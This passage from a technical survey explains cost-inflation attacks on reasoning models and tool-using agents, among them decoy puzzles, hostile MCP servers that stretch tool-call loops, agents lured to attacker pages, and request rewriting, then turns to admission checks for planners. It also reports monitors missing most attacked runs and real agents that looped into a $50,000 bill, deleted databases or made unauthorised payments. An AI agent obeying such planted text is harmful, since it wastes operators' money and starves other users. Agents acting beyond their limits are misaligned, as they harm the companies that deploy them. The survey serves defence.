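score = α × (tokens with the added text ÷ tokens without it) + β × (1 if the answer is the same, otherwise 0).

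The weights α and β determine how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. After the initial set, the search ran for 50 rounds and tested up to 30 candidates in each. GPT-4o wrote the candidates, and DeepSeek-R1 was the test model. After each round, the program discarded candidates that were too similar to each other, to keep the search from getting stuck on variations of one idea.

Token counts vary between runs even for the same text. OverThink's search therefore averages several runs and uses the logarithm of the count as the score, which keeps one unusually long response from dominating.

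### Other ways to prolong reasoning

In POT ("prompt-only overthinking"), the attacker adds a natural-sounding phrase to the user's question, for example through a malicious browser extension. The phrase encourages the model to work through the question more thoroughly than necessary. The attack doesn't need a poisoned page or a separate puzzle.

A decoy adds a roughly fixed amount of reasoning, but the amount POT adds depends on the question. On MathQA, a set of school-level problems, POT added about 5,300 tokens to o1's reasoning. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, it added about 13,000. The amplification factor was still lower for AIME (3.1 compared with 8.3) because those problems already needed over 6,000 tokens without the attack.

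In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead break the logic of the question. Their program splits mathematics problems into premises and a final question, then deletes premises, moves them between problems or swaps the final questions. It scores each altered problem by the length of the model's response and the number of words in it that signal hesitation. On competition-level problems, responses averaged 6,258 tokens when the score counted only length and 18,315 when hesitation had a weight of 30%. The attack needs only about 60 queries to the target model.

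These broken problems complicate the explanation that checkable steps cause long reasoning, because many of them have no correct answer for the model to check. The explanation may still hold if the model can find contradictions in each attempt but never reaches an answer that would let it stop.

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that use tools. A short piece of text first induces the agent to open a page that the attacker controls. The page contains a demanding problem and an instruction to keep reasoning at length. The agent rereads its history before every step, so the instruction can prolong later steps too.

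Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, put the text on a sign. They target vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text and can therefore read a sign in front of a robot's camera. To save time, their search usually generates only the first 32 tokens of a response and checks them for words that tend to precede long reasoning. This takes about three seconds, while a full response could take more than 80.

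| Attack | What the attacker needs | Largest increase in the main tests | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | Control of a page or file that the model reads | 46 times the reasoning tokens | Usually little change |
| POT | A way to add words to the user's question | 8.3 times the reasoning tokens | Accuracy 2 to 5 points lower |
| Genetic algorithm | Ordinary access to the model | 26.1 times the longest output | No correct answer to preserve |
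| OTora | A web page, and text that leads the agent to it | 10.8 times the reasoning tokens | Almost no change |
| Robot signs | A readable sign in the camera's view | 6.96 times the response time | The decision may change |

The figure for the genetic algorithm comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose longest response to the competition problems grew from 467 to 12,206 tokens. The attack had less effect on other models. Average output on the same problems rose about fourfold for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini's average rose by only 30% on simple arithmetic problems.

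OTora works best when the attacker can inspect the model's internal calculations, which is possible only if the developer has published the model. With that access, Li and colleagues got a shopping agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 to open their page in up to 95% of attempts. Its tasks then took 325 seconds instead of 30. Without that access, they got agents based on two older commercial models to open the page in 39% to 58% of attempts. The full attack is less likely to succeed, because the agent must also act on what it finds on the page. Li and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates of the two steps, which gives about 87% for the Llama agent and 48% for one based on GPT-3.5.

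The robot attack increased response time most on Gemma 3, the model that Han and colleagues had used to develop the signs. On the two models not used to develop them, the strongest signs increased response time by factors of 2.24 and 3.11. A printed sign about two metres from a real robot's camera slowed the three models by factors of 2.03 to 4.74.

In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to decide what a vehicle should do when a sign carried random text, and 47.7 seconds when it carried the attack. Even eight seconds would be too slow in traffic, so designers would already have to use faster models or avoid using slow ones for urgent decisions. The experiment therefore shows that signs can prolong reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of danger to vehicles.

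The factors in the table don't rank the attacks, because each study used different models and questions. Results for OverThink also vary between studies. Kumar and colleagues found that it usually changed accuracy little, but POT reports that adding OverThink's decoys to mathematics questions lowered accuracy from at least 94% to between 70% and 84%. Han and colleagues put text from OverThink on signs and found almost no slowdown in two of their three models. A decoy that works well in one setting can evidently fail in another, so an attacker has to test it under conditions close to the target's.

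### Larger puzzles can get less reasoning

An attacker might expect a bigger puzzle to make the model produce more tokens. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi. On small puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models while using fewer tokens. On medium ones, the extra reasoning helped. On the largest, both kinds failed completely.

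According to PPC Land's *Apple study exposes fundamental limits in AI reasoning models through puzzle tests*, models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, up to a certain size, and then for less time, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Unlike a classical planner, a language model can stop before it finds a solution, so a puzzle of moderate size may use more of the victim's compute than a huge one.

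*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiments did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out long answers. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs 32,767 moves. At five tokens per move, the list alone would take over 160,000 tokens, although a program of a few lines can generate it. When Lawsen asked for such a program instead of the moves, several models solved the 15-disc puzzle easily, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Thinking AI isn't so smart after all, Apple study finds*.

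Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original study also had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. But running out of tokens doesn't account for all the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi tests described in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no response reached the 30,000-token limit, and the paper concludes that the limit wasn't the main obstacle.

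For an attacker, the fact that the models stopped early matters more than why they failed. The puzzle size that produces the longest reasoning probably differs between models, and these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 and Fable 5 used more tokens under OverThink, which suggests that newer models may keep reasoning for longer, but those tests kept the puzzle the same and so don't show how reasoning grows with puzzle size.

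### How far the comparison with exponential search holds

The provider or operator limits how many tokens a language model may generate, so its answer can't keep growing exponentially with the size of the task, as a planner's search can. If the limit is *C* tokens and an ordinary request uses *r*, the amplification factor can't exceed *C*/*r*.

If a model is limited to 32,768 tokens and an ordinary request uses 560, an attack can increase token use by a factor of at most about 59. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an input of only 99 tokens produced exactly 32,768 tokens of output. This is 2¹⁵, so the model had probably hit its limit. At 50 tokens per second, such a response would take 11 minutes, and at $50 per million tokens it would cost $1.64. A planner without a time limit could run for years on a similarly short request.

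The harm to a service therefore comes mainly from repetition. If GPT-5 reads a page with the strongest OverThink decoy for 10,000 questions a day, and each question uses about 15,000 extra tokens, the total is 150 million extra tokens a day, which cost $1,500 at $10 per million. The attacker only has to edit the page once, and the requests come from honest users, so blocking suspicious accounts wouldn't help.

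A token limit can also leave the user with no answer instead of a slow one, because the model may use all its tokens on the decoy and have none left for the user's question. Kumar and colleagues note that the customer may pay for the empty response.

Exponential search becomes possible again when the model has tools. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a coding agent generated a plan to solve the decoy with a program, on the grounds that calculating it by hand was unreliable. That decoy was a small puzzle, but a program that tried every possible solution to a larger one could run for hours while the model generated no tokens, just as a solver can in a hybrid agent. A token limit also applies to each answer separately, so an agent that calls the model 20 times during one task can reach the limit 20 times.

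## Runaway tool calls in language-model agents

An agent can stay within its token limit on every answer and still run up a large bill, because the limit doesn't cap the number of answers. If something keeps the agent loop from ending, such as a tool that never returns a complete result, the agent keeps making calls. Each call takes time or costs money, and some leave behind data that takes up memory or disk space.

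### How the loop multiplies cost

Some agents split a task into subtasks and start a new copy of themselves for each one. The copies can split their subtasks again. If every task produces *b* subtasks and the splitting goes on for *d* levels, the total number of tasks is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1).

An agent that splits each task into 5 subtasks, down to 4 levels, creates 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 tasks. A limit on the number of levels doesn't help much if an attacker can increase the number of subtasks, for example by planting a long list of related topics in a web page. With 20 subtasks per task, four levels make 168,421 tasks.

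Forcepoint's simulation used a poisoned source of this kind. According to SC Media, a research agent without limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, while an agent with several limits stopped after one call, at a cost of 2 cents. But Forcepoint had capped the demonstration at 500 calls, so the 500-fold difference reflects the cap rather than the strength of the attack.

Retries at several levels also multiply the number of calls. Suppose the traffic service that the delivery agent relies on is down. The program that contacts the service tries three times before it reports a failure, the agent runs that program three times, and a supervising agent starts the whole task three times, so the service is contacted 27 times. If the agent instead keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. An attacker who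 controls the tool can make *p* zero, so the agent never stops. Returning a result with one item missing can also lead the model to repeat the call, even without an error. A simple check for repeated calls may not catch this, because the model can word each call a little differently.

Long runs are also expensive because the agent normally resends the whole history to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 200,000 on the hundredth. Over 100 turns, that makes

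2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million input tokens,

although only 200,000 of them are new. The total grows with the square of the number of turns, like the comparisons in an attacked hash table, so 200 turns process 40.2 million tokens. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed and cached. If a repeated token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the 100 turns cost the same as 1.19 million new tokens, which is still about six times the price of the new text alone.

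SC Media quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 list in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 on the hundredth. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, but the whole session costs about $25 if the rise is steady. Turns of equal length would raise the cost per turn only 100-fold instead of 500-fold, so the later turns in OWASP's example must add more text than the first.

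These effects multiply each other. If an agent splits a task into 781 subtasks and attempts each one three times, with ten turns per attempt, the model processes about 258 million input tokens, assuming each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model reprocesses all earlier turns. A single attempt at one task would take 110,000 tokens.

### A tool that prolongs its own use

An attacker who runs one of the agent's tools can exploit this repetition without making the agent's answer wrong. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools. An outside company can offer tools through an MCP server, a program that describes the tools to the agent and carries out the agent's calls.

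Suppose the delivery agent asks such a server about traffic on the harbour road. An honest server returns the report immediately. The hostile server does the following:

1. It presents the request as a procedure with several steps, and asks the agent to call again for each step.
2. It requires every call to include the step number and a long list of filler values, which the model has to write out in full.
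3. If the model shortens the list, the server returns an error message and asks for the same step again.
4. After a set number of correct calls, it returns the genuine traffic report.

The attacker changes only the text the agent reads and the timing of the tool's result. The tool keeps its name and eventually does its job, so an operator who checks only the final answers would find nothing wrong. The agent has to be connected to the attacker's server, but the attacker doesn't need access to the model, the agent's code or the user's request.

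Zhou and colleagues improved the server's wording with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out variations and spends more trials on the promising ones. Each version of the server is a point in a tree, and each branch from it is a small edit to the text. From version *v*, the search picks the edited version *u* with the highest value of

*Q*(*u*) + *C* × √(ln(1 + *N*(*v*)) / (1 + *N*(*u*))).

*Q*(*u*) is the average score of *u* so far, *N* is the number of times the search has visited a version, and the constant *C* sets how strongly the search favours versions it has rarely tried. The search first looks for wording that makes the agent follow all the steps, and then for wording that makes the agent write more at each step.

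The tests covered six models and two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench (261 requests) and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (203 requests). The results on BFCL were:

| Model | Output tokens, honest server | Output tokens, hostile server | Amplification factor | Success, honest server | Attack worked and answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
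| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed 32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5% | 82.7% |

Mistral Large has the highest factor because it normally writes so few tokens. Under attack, it wrote fewer than any other model. At $10 per million tokens, the attack would raise the cost of its average task from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. On ToolBench, the factors ranged from 66 to 483.

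The last column of the table counts only runs in which the attack worked and the answer was correct. A correct answer without a long chain of calls counts as a failure, so the models' accuracy may have fallen by less than the table suggests.

The factors also depend on the limits the researchers chose. They allowed six tool calls per task and 16,384 tokens per response, or 98,304 tokens across six responses. Seed's average of 90,298 was 92% of that. An agent that permitted more calls could probably be made to generate more tokens. Zhou and colleagues also tested a decoy puzzle from OverThink, placed in the user's question, and the highest average was about 13,000 tokens. The tool server can cause more output because it prolongs several responses instead of one.

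Most of the extra output doesn't depend on the automated search. With a hand-written version of the hostile server, the models averaged between about 33,000 and 71,000 tokens across the two collections. The search mainly made the attack more reliable. For Qwen on ToolBench, it raised the share of runs with both a long chain and a correct answer from 51.3% to 80.5%.

The attack also slows other users' work on the same machine. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text in the key-value cache, a part of the graphics processors' memory. Ordinary requests typically used less than 1% of this cache, but the attack used 35% to 74% at its peak. The speed of ordinary work running alongside the attack fell by 35% to 66%, depending on the model and the task collection.

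All of this took place in a simulator, on tasks that need one tool. A real delivery request may involve several tools and thousands of tokens even without an attack, which would make the factor of 658 much smaller. The number of added tokens is therefore more informative than the factor, as it was for OverThink.

### Rewriting the request

An attacker who doesn't control any tools can try to get the same effect through the wording of a request. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) rewrite a request so that it keeps its meaning but leads the agent to call more tools before it answers. The attacker can only send requests and observe what the agent does. The attacker can't just tell the agent to repeat an action 100 times, because an operator would easily spot the instruction.

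Li and Wang assume that the agent has a finite budget of *K*_max tool calls. If a rewritten request uses *K* calls, its score is

5 × *K*/*K*_max + 5 × (similarity − 1)/2.

A program measures the similarity by comparing the meanings of the two texts, and gives a 1 if they match completely. The first term rewards extra calls, and the second is a penalty for changing the meaning. For example, if the budget is 10 calls and the original request uses 1, the original scores 0.5. A rewrite that uses 6 calls and has a similarity of 0.9 scores 3 − 0.25 = 2.75, so it counts as a success.

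One language model writes the new versions and another criticises them. After several rounds on a small set of sample requests, a third model compares the successful rewrites with the originals and extracts general rules for rewriting. The attacker can then apply these rules to a new request in one step, without testing it on the agent first.

Li and Wang tested the attack on six models with 12 tools, and report that it worked across tasks in mathematics, science, medicine and other areas. The agent's call budget limits the attack. If an ordinary request uses 2 calls and the budget is 20, the attack can increase the number of calls at most tenfold. The cost may rise by more or less, since a web search and a calculation have very different prices.

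Some of the test requests reached the call limit even before Li and Wang rewrote them. They left these requests out of the statistics because the attack couldn't add any calls. But the requests matter to operators because they show that reaching the limit is not by itself a sign of an attack.

### Filling the memory or the disk

A few cheap calls can also disable an agent if each one leaves something behind. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, examined how 20 popular open-source agents handle the data they collect while working. They found 2,025 places in the code that might let a user take up too much memory or disk space, and grouped them by when the agent frees the space again:

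| When the agent frees the space | Share of places | What an attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the turn | 77.3% | Use it all up with a single request | Make the agent load the same huge web page 1,000 times |
| After the session | 14.1% | Send many requests in one session | Fill the stored history with the results of database queries |
| Never | 8.6% | Send requests in any number of sessions | Make the agent download files that it never deletes |

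The download example comes from a real agent that limits each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 megabytes, and each session to about ten requests. Files from earlier sessions stay on the disk, so 34 downloads spread over four sessions would be enough to fill a 10-gigabyte disk. None of these requests takes long or involves a hard planning task.

In the history example, a different agent keeps every request and result in memory until the session ends. By default, it doesn't send this history to the model, so the history can grow until memory is full. Resending it would give the model more text to process each turn, but would limit the damage, because the session would stop once the history exceeded what the model can read.

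To find such flaws automatically, Luo and colleagues built a testing tool called AgentDoS. It works as follows:

1. It analyses the agent's code to find the places that store data, works out when each one frees the space, and discards those that a user's request can't affect.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, writes a request in plain English that should lead the agent to one of these places.
3. If the agent does something else, the language model revises the request.
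4. Once a request reaches the right place, the language model revises it further to use more memory or disk space. It can include links to test files of up to 30 gigabytes.
5. The tool repeats the request, either in one session or in new ones, depending on when the agent frees the space. If the agent stops responding, the tool reports a vulnerability.

It found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of the vulnerabilities, all in three agents (AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI), have received CVE identifiers, which are entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws.

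Testing took about six hours of processor time per agent and cost an average of $44.30 in language-model fees. The total for all 20 agents was $886, or about $25 per vulnerability. An attacker could therefore afford to run the same tests, at least on agents whose code is public.

The count of 36 is probably too low. Luo and colleagues checked a random sample of 103 places the tool had not reported, and two were vulnerable. If the sample is representative, there may be almost 40 more among the rest, although an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. However, the tests gave each agent only the minimum hardware it needed (4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space where the developers hadn't specified any), and filling a larger server would take more requests or bigger files.

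AgentDoS tests for exhausted memory and disk space, so its results are of little use for estimating how often a user can make an agent compute for too long. They do show that a time limit on each run isn't enough. Stopping a planner immediately frees the processor for other requests, but a full disk stays full after the attacker has left, and the agent may fail for every user until someone deletes the files.

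Deleting downloaded documents isn't always simple, because an agent may need some of them again later in the conversation, and developers can't predict which ones. In the five best-known agents, 62.1% of the places that never free their space hold operational records such as logs, so even an agent that downloads nothing can slowly fill its disk with them.

### A $50,000 loop without an attacker

Runaway agents have already cost companies money by accident. *AI risk and resilience*, a September 2026 report from Google's security company Mandiant, includes the case of an accounting agent that entered a loop. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions in progress.

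This works out to more than four calls per second, at about $3.30 per call. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail, though second-hand. A financial company was using the agent to look for errors in its ledger. The agent found a corrupted entry, the tool that should have formatted the entry failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct it.

If Churchill's account is right, one bad record was enough to start the loop, and an outsider might be able to supply one, since many companies let suppliers submit invoices electronically. But an attacker would have to know what kind of record sets off the loop and get it past the company's checks on incoming invoices, and the agent would have to fail in the same way each time. The accident shows how much money an agent can spend before anyone stops it, but not how easily someone could cause such a loop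 on purpose.

Accidents of this kind are hard to count. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and confirmed 344 in which a company's AI agent caused damage, 188 of them without an outside attacker. These 344 incidents include runaway spending, but also deleted databases and unauthorised payments. Companies may also be more likely to report a spectacular failure than a loop that wasted a few hundred dollars.

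### Confirmed attacks use stolen keys

Criminals deliberately run up large AI bills, but no confirmed case involves trapping an agent in a loop. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes attackers who steal the keys a company's software uses to access language models, then resell that access. In one case, someone with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. One resale service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use.

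These thefts show that attackers can cause enormous costs within hours and that some victims notice too late, but not that a hostile web page or tool can do the same. The thief sends requests directly to the model, bypassing the agent and any limits built into its loop. Google's researchers also mention people who manipulate customer-support chatbots into writing code for them. That attack goes through the company's own application, but the attacker wants free work from the model and so has no reason to make the chatbot loop.

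Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case in which an outsider deliberately drove a company's agent into runaway tool calls. One likely reason is that attackers can sell stolen access but earn nothing directly from a looping agent. Someone who wants to harm a competitor or extort a company would still have a motive.

The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A company whose agent makes thousands of unexpected calls may attribute them to a software fault, particularly if the answers are still correct. In the tests of the hostile tool server, three monitoring methods, including two models trained to spot unsafe behaviour, each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs.

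## Checking a request's cost before planning starts

An operator can refuse an expensive request before the planner starts on it. This is an admission check, and it is only worth running if it takes far less computing time than the planning it might prevent. If a language model translates the requests, the check also has to read the formal task that the model produces, because a twelve-word message can describe 2,000 deliveries. Operators can choose from four types of check, or combine them:

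| Check | What it reads | What it computes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size cap | The translated task | Numbers of objects, goals, parameters and possible specific actions | A limit on grounding, but not on search |
| Restricted request language | The form of the request | Whether it fits an approved template or class | Polynomial planning time, if someone has proved it for that class |
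| Static cost analysis | The request and the known limits on its parts | An upper bound on the work | The work stays below the bound if the limits hold |
| Learned prediction | Measurable features of the task | An estimated running time | Nothing |

### Limits on size

A size cap counts the objects, the goal conditions and the parameters of each general action. It can also estimate the number of specific actions without grounding the task. For each general action, it multiplies together the number of objects that fit each parameter. For the delivery service with 3 trucks, 10 locations and 10 packages, the estimate is 300 drives, 300 loads and 300 unloads. The total of 900 is slightly above the true 870 because it includes drives from a location to itself.

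Suppose the operator accepts at most 10,000 specific actions. If a partner company adds an action with five untyped parameters, the estimate for 23 objects is over 6.4 million, so the check rejects the task before the planner uses any memory. It also rejects the 2,000 deliveries in the twelve-word message, because they have 120,000 loading and unloading actions. If conditions may contain alternatives, the check must also multiply the estimate by the number of combinations.

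Limiting the number of parameters is a cruder test than capping the number of specific actions. A limit of four would exclude the action that swaps two packages between two trucks, which has five parameters. But the types of those parameters allow only an estimated 10 × 10 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 9,000 specific actions, which brings the total for the whole task to 9,900, within the cap.

The right cap depends on the planner. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) reports that no planner in the first competition, in 1998, solved a problem with more than about 25,000 specific actions, and that planners became unreliable beyond 10,000. Planners have since improved, so a cap based on those figures would reject requests that a current planner could handle.

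The same cap also allows the original delivery task, with its 870 actions and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ states. If the customer asks for the plan with the fewest actions, the planner may have to search a large part of that space. Lowering the cap wouldn't solve this, because Rieffel and colleagues' hard navigation and scheduling tasks had as few as 10 to 40 specific actions, and a cap low enough to exclude them would also exclude every ordinary delivery.

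### Restricting what users can ask for

The operator can also restrict what a request may contain instead of measuring it. The delivery service could offer a form that accepts only a list of up to 20 packages and a destination for each. A short program can answer every such request without search by having one truck deliver the packages one by one.

The form is safe because it has no field for "as little fuel as you can", a maximum plan length or pairs of packages that must not share a truck, each of which can make a request much harder to solve. Some honest customers need these options, and the operator would have to turn those customers away or write a fast method for each option he adds. A language model can fill in the form from a customer's message, but this protects the solver only if the model has no other way to call the solver.

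A more flexible approach is to accept any task from a class for which someone has proved a polynomial bound. Bäckström and Nebel (1995), in *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning*, studied classes like this with industrial control in mind. They describe the world with variables, such as the position of a truck, and combine three restrictions:

- Each action changes only one variable.
- If several actions depend on a variable without changing it, they all need it to have the same value.
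- For each value of a variable, at most one action can produce it.

A planner can find a shortest plan in polynomial time if a task meets all three restrictions. If the operator drops the rule that only one action can produce each value, the planner can still find a plan in polynomial time, though not necessarily a shortest one. If the operator also drops either of the other two restrictions, even the shortest plan may be exponentially long.

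Checking a task against these rules is easy, but as with Bylander's polynomial cases, few useful tasks pass. The delivery service breaks two of the rules. Loading at the harbour needs a truck at the harbour, while loading at the depot needs one at the depot. And three actions, one for each truck, can put a package at the airport.

### Why a task without circular dependencies can still be hard

An operator might look for a structural test that more tasks can pass. One candidate uses the causal graph, which records which variables depend on which. The graph has an arrow from variable *u* to variable *v* if some action that changes *v* also needs or changes *u*. In the delivery service, loading a package requires a truck in the right place, so an arrow runs from each of the 3 trucks to each of the 10 packages, making 30 in total. Packages don't affect where trucks can drive, so no arrows run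 from packages to trucks and the graph has no cycles.

Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013) proved in *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete when the causal graph has no cycles, even if each action has at most two preconditions. Such tasks can therefore be hard, even though the planner could decide what should happen to the packages and then work out the truck movements without disturbing a package.

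The proof builds loops out of actions. A small group of variables forces any plan to try a variable *x*₁ first as false and then as true. A similar group does the same for *x*₂, but changing *x*₁ resets this second group, so the plan must go through both values of *x*₂ for each value of *x*₁. With *n* nested groups, every plan must go through all 2^*n* combinations. The task can then check a logical formula against the combinations, which is enough to represent any problem in PSPACE. All the arrows still run from the outer loops to the inner ones and then to the variables that keep count.

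Jonsson and colleagues also found a stricter test that does work for satisficing planning. If the causal graph has no cycles and the actions can change each variable, considered on its own, from any value to any other, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. The lenient delivery service passes this test because trucks can always drive back and packages can always move again.

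But the guarantee covers only deciding whether a plan exists. The row of switches described earlier passes the same test even though its shortest plan has 2^*n* − 1 flips. Deciding whether there is a plan within a given length is PSPACE-complete for this class, so the guarantee doesn't cover a request that adds "in at most 30 steps". Requests with fuel limits fail the test because driving changes both a truck's position and its fuel level, which puts arrows in both directions between the two variables and creates a cycle.

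### What a limit on plan length can guarantee

If the hardest plans are very long, the operator could accept only requests for plans of at most *k* actions. With *n* specific actions, there are about *n*^*k* sequences to try. For any fixed *k*, this number is polynomial in *n*, but it can still be far too large. With *n* = 870 and *k* = 10, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁹ sequences.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time

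*f*(*k*) × *n*^*c*,

where *f* can be any computable function of the parameter *k*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *k*. The running time may grow explosively with *k*, but for small *k* it grows only moderately with the size of the task. If planning took 2^*k* × *n*² steps, for example, the same request would need about 775 million, and doubling the number of actions would multiply this by 4. With *n*^*k*, doubling the actions multiplies the work by 1,024.

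*A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues, 2013) shows when planning has this property, with plan length as the parameter. If actions have no preconditions, planning takes polynomial time when each action has one effect, and is fixed-parameter tractable when each has at most two. If actions may have three effects, or even a single precondition, planning is W[1]-complete or W[2]-complete, and researchers believe that such problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

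Almost every useful action has a precondition, so a length limit and simple actions aren't enough for a general guarantee. Planning for a particular service may still be easier than for the class its actions belong to, but an operator who wants a guarantee has to prove it for their own set of actions.

### Calculating an upper bound

Some services, such as those that use GraphQL, can calculate the most work a request could cause. GraphQL is a language programs use to request data from web services. A query can ask for a list, then for another list inside each entry, and so on, so a short query can request an enormous amount of data. Cha, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis*, cite a survey in which over 80% of the commercial or large open-source services studied allowed queries whose results grow exponentially with the query's length.

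Their analysis reads the query without running it. For each list, it takes the maximum number of entries *l*, either from the query ("the first 20") or from a default the operator has set. If each entry has weight *w*, the list contributes at most

*l* × (*w* + the cost of everything requested inside each entry).

Someone might ask the delivery service for 10 locations, up to 20 packages at each and the last 5 tracking events for each package. With every weight set to 1, the response contains at most 10 × (1 + 20 × (1 + 5)) = 1,210 objects. A similar formula gives the number of fetches the server has to make.

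Cha and colleagues proved that the result is an upper bound if the lists respect their limits. They tested the analysis on 10,000 random queries to GitHub and Yelp and found no underestimates. The median query took 3 milliseconds to analyse, and the time grows in proportion to the query's length. The predicted number of objects exceeded the actual number by less than 50% for 84% of GitHub queries, but for only 30% of Yelp queries, because the data often contained fewer entries than the query allowed.

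Simpler methods made larger errors. Two open-source tools underestimated the cost of about 64% of the GitHub queries, partly because they counted some lists as a single item. GitHub's own check had a similar flaw. It accepted an exponentially large query from the researchers, and the server ran it until it timed out. GitHub has since fixed the check. Yelp refused queries with more than four levels of nesting, but four nested lists of 100 entries each can still produce 100 million objects.

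The proof assumes that the service obeys its own limits, which it may not. The researchers found two Yelp fields that ignored the requested maximum, and Yelp confirmed the bug. To avoid harming the services, they tested only queries with an estimated cost of at most 1,000, so only the proof covers the very large queries an attacker would send.

### Why planning has no equally good bound

An upper bound on planning work is also easy to compute, because a planner that stores the states it has visited never needs to expand more states than the task has. But this bound is much too loose to be useful, since it is the same whether the customer wants any plan or the shortest one. A cap on it low enough to block the slow requests would also block the easy ones.

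The work needed to answer a GraphQL query is easier to estimate in advance because the query describes the shape of its answer, and the server only has to fill it in. Cha and colleagues note that estimates are harder for ordinary database queries, because the database may change the order in which it reads its tables. Estimating is harder still for a planner, which has to choose every action and its order. The amount of work depends on how many wrong choices the heuristic lets it avoid.

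A check that always distinguished fast runs from slow ones would be as hard as planning itself. In the translation of a Turing machine into a planning task, the planner never has more than one action to choose from. A machine that always stops can be modified to count to a number far larger than the length of its original computation before it answers no. A planner that searches forward step by step then finishes much sooner if the answer is yes than if it is no. A check that could tell these cases apart in polynomial time would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

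An operator can check exactly whether a request fits within a time limit by running the planner for that long. If the request needs less than ten seconds, the operator finds out within ten seconds and has the plan as well. Some tests of a task's structure also require finding a plan. *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014) describes TorchLight, a tool that analyses how well a heuristic will guide a planner. TorchLight leaves out one natural test, whether a state lies in a "valley" from which the heuristic has to get worse before it gets better, because the answer would require finding a plan from that state. Any check faster than running the planner will get some requests wrong.

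### A commercial solver that refuses complex input

Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon Web Services' Bedrock platform for language models, test whether a chatbot's answers follow a company's rules, for example on parental leave. They use the same translate-and-solve design as a hybrid planning agent. Language models translate the conversation into logic, and a solver checks the result against the rules.

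According to the August 2026 version of AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the service still returns a "too complex" result. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists three triggers: too many variables, rules that interact in overly complex ways, and non-linear arithmetic such as exponents. Text length also matters, and AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of one very long answer with hundreds of connected claims about benefits, holidays and insurance.

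The check may not happen entirely before solving starts. AWS says this result means that the service can't process the input within its time limits, and non-linear arithmetic can also cause a timeout, so the solver may already have done some work when it stops. AWS charges for every validation request, whatever the outcome.

The refusal can help an attacker. The service only reports its findings, and the company's own software controls what happens next. If that software sends out any answer the solver didn't reject, a user could get a false answer past the check by making the chatbot's reply too complex to verify. AWS recommends splitting the input into smaller parts or telling the user that the answer could not be verified. Similarly, a planning agent that uses a solver to check whether a plan is safe shouldn't carry out a plan the solver couldn't verify.

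### Predicting the running time

An operator can also estimate running time from experience. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, describe how to build a model for this:

1. Run the solver on many example inputs and record how long each one takes.
2. Calculate a list of features for each input, such as its size or how strongly its parts are connected.
3. Train a model to predict the running time from the features, using its logarithm so that a few very slow runs don't dominate.
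4. For a new input, calculate the same features and read off the prediction.

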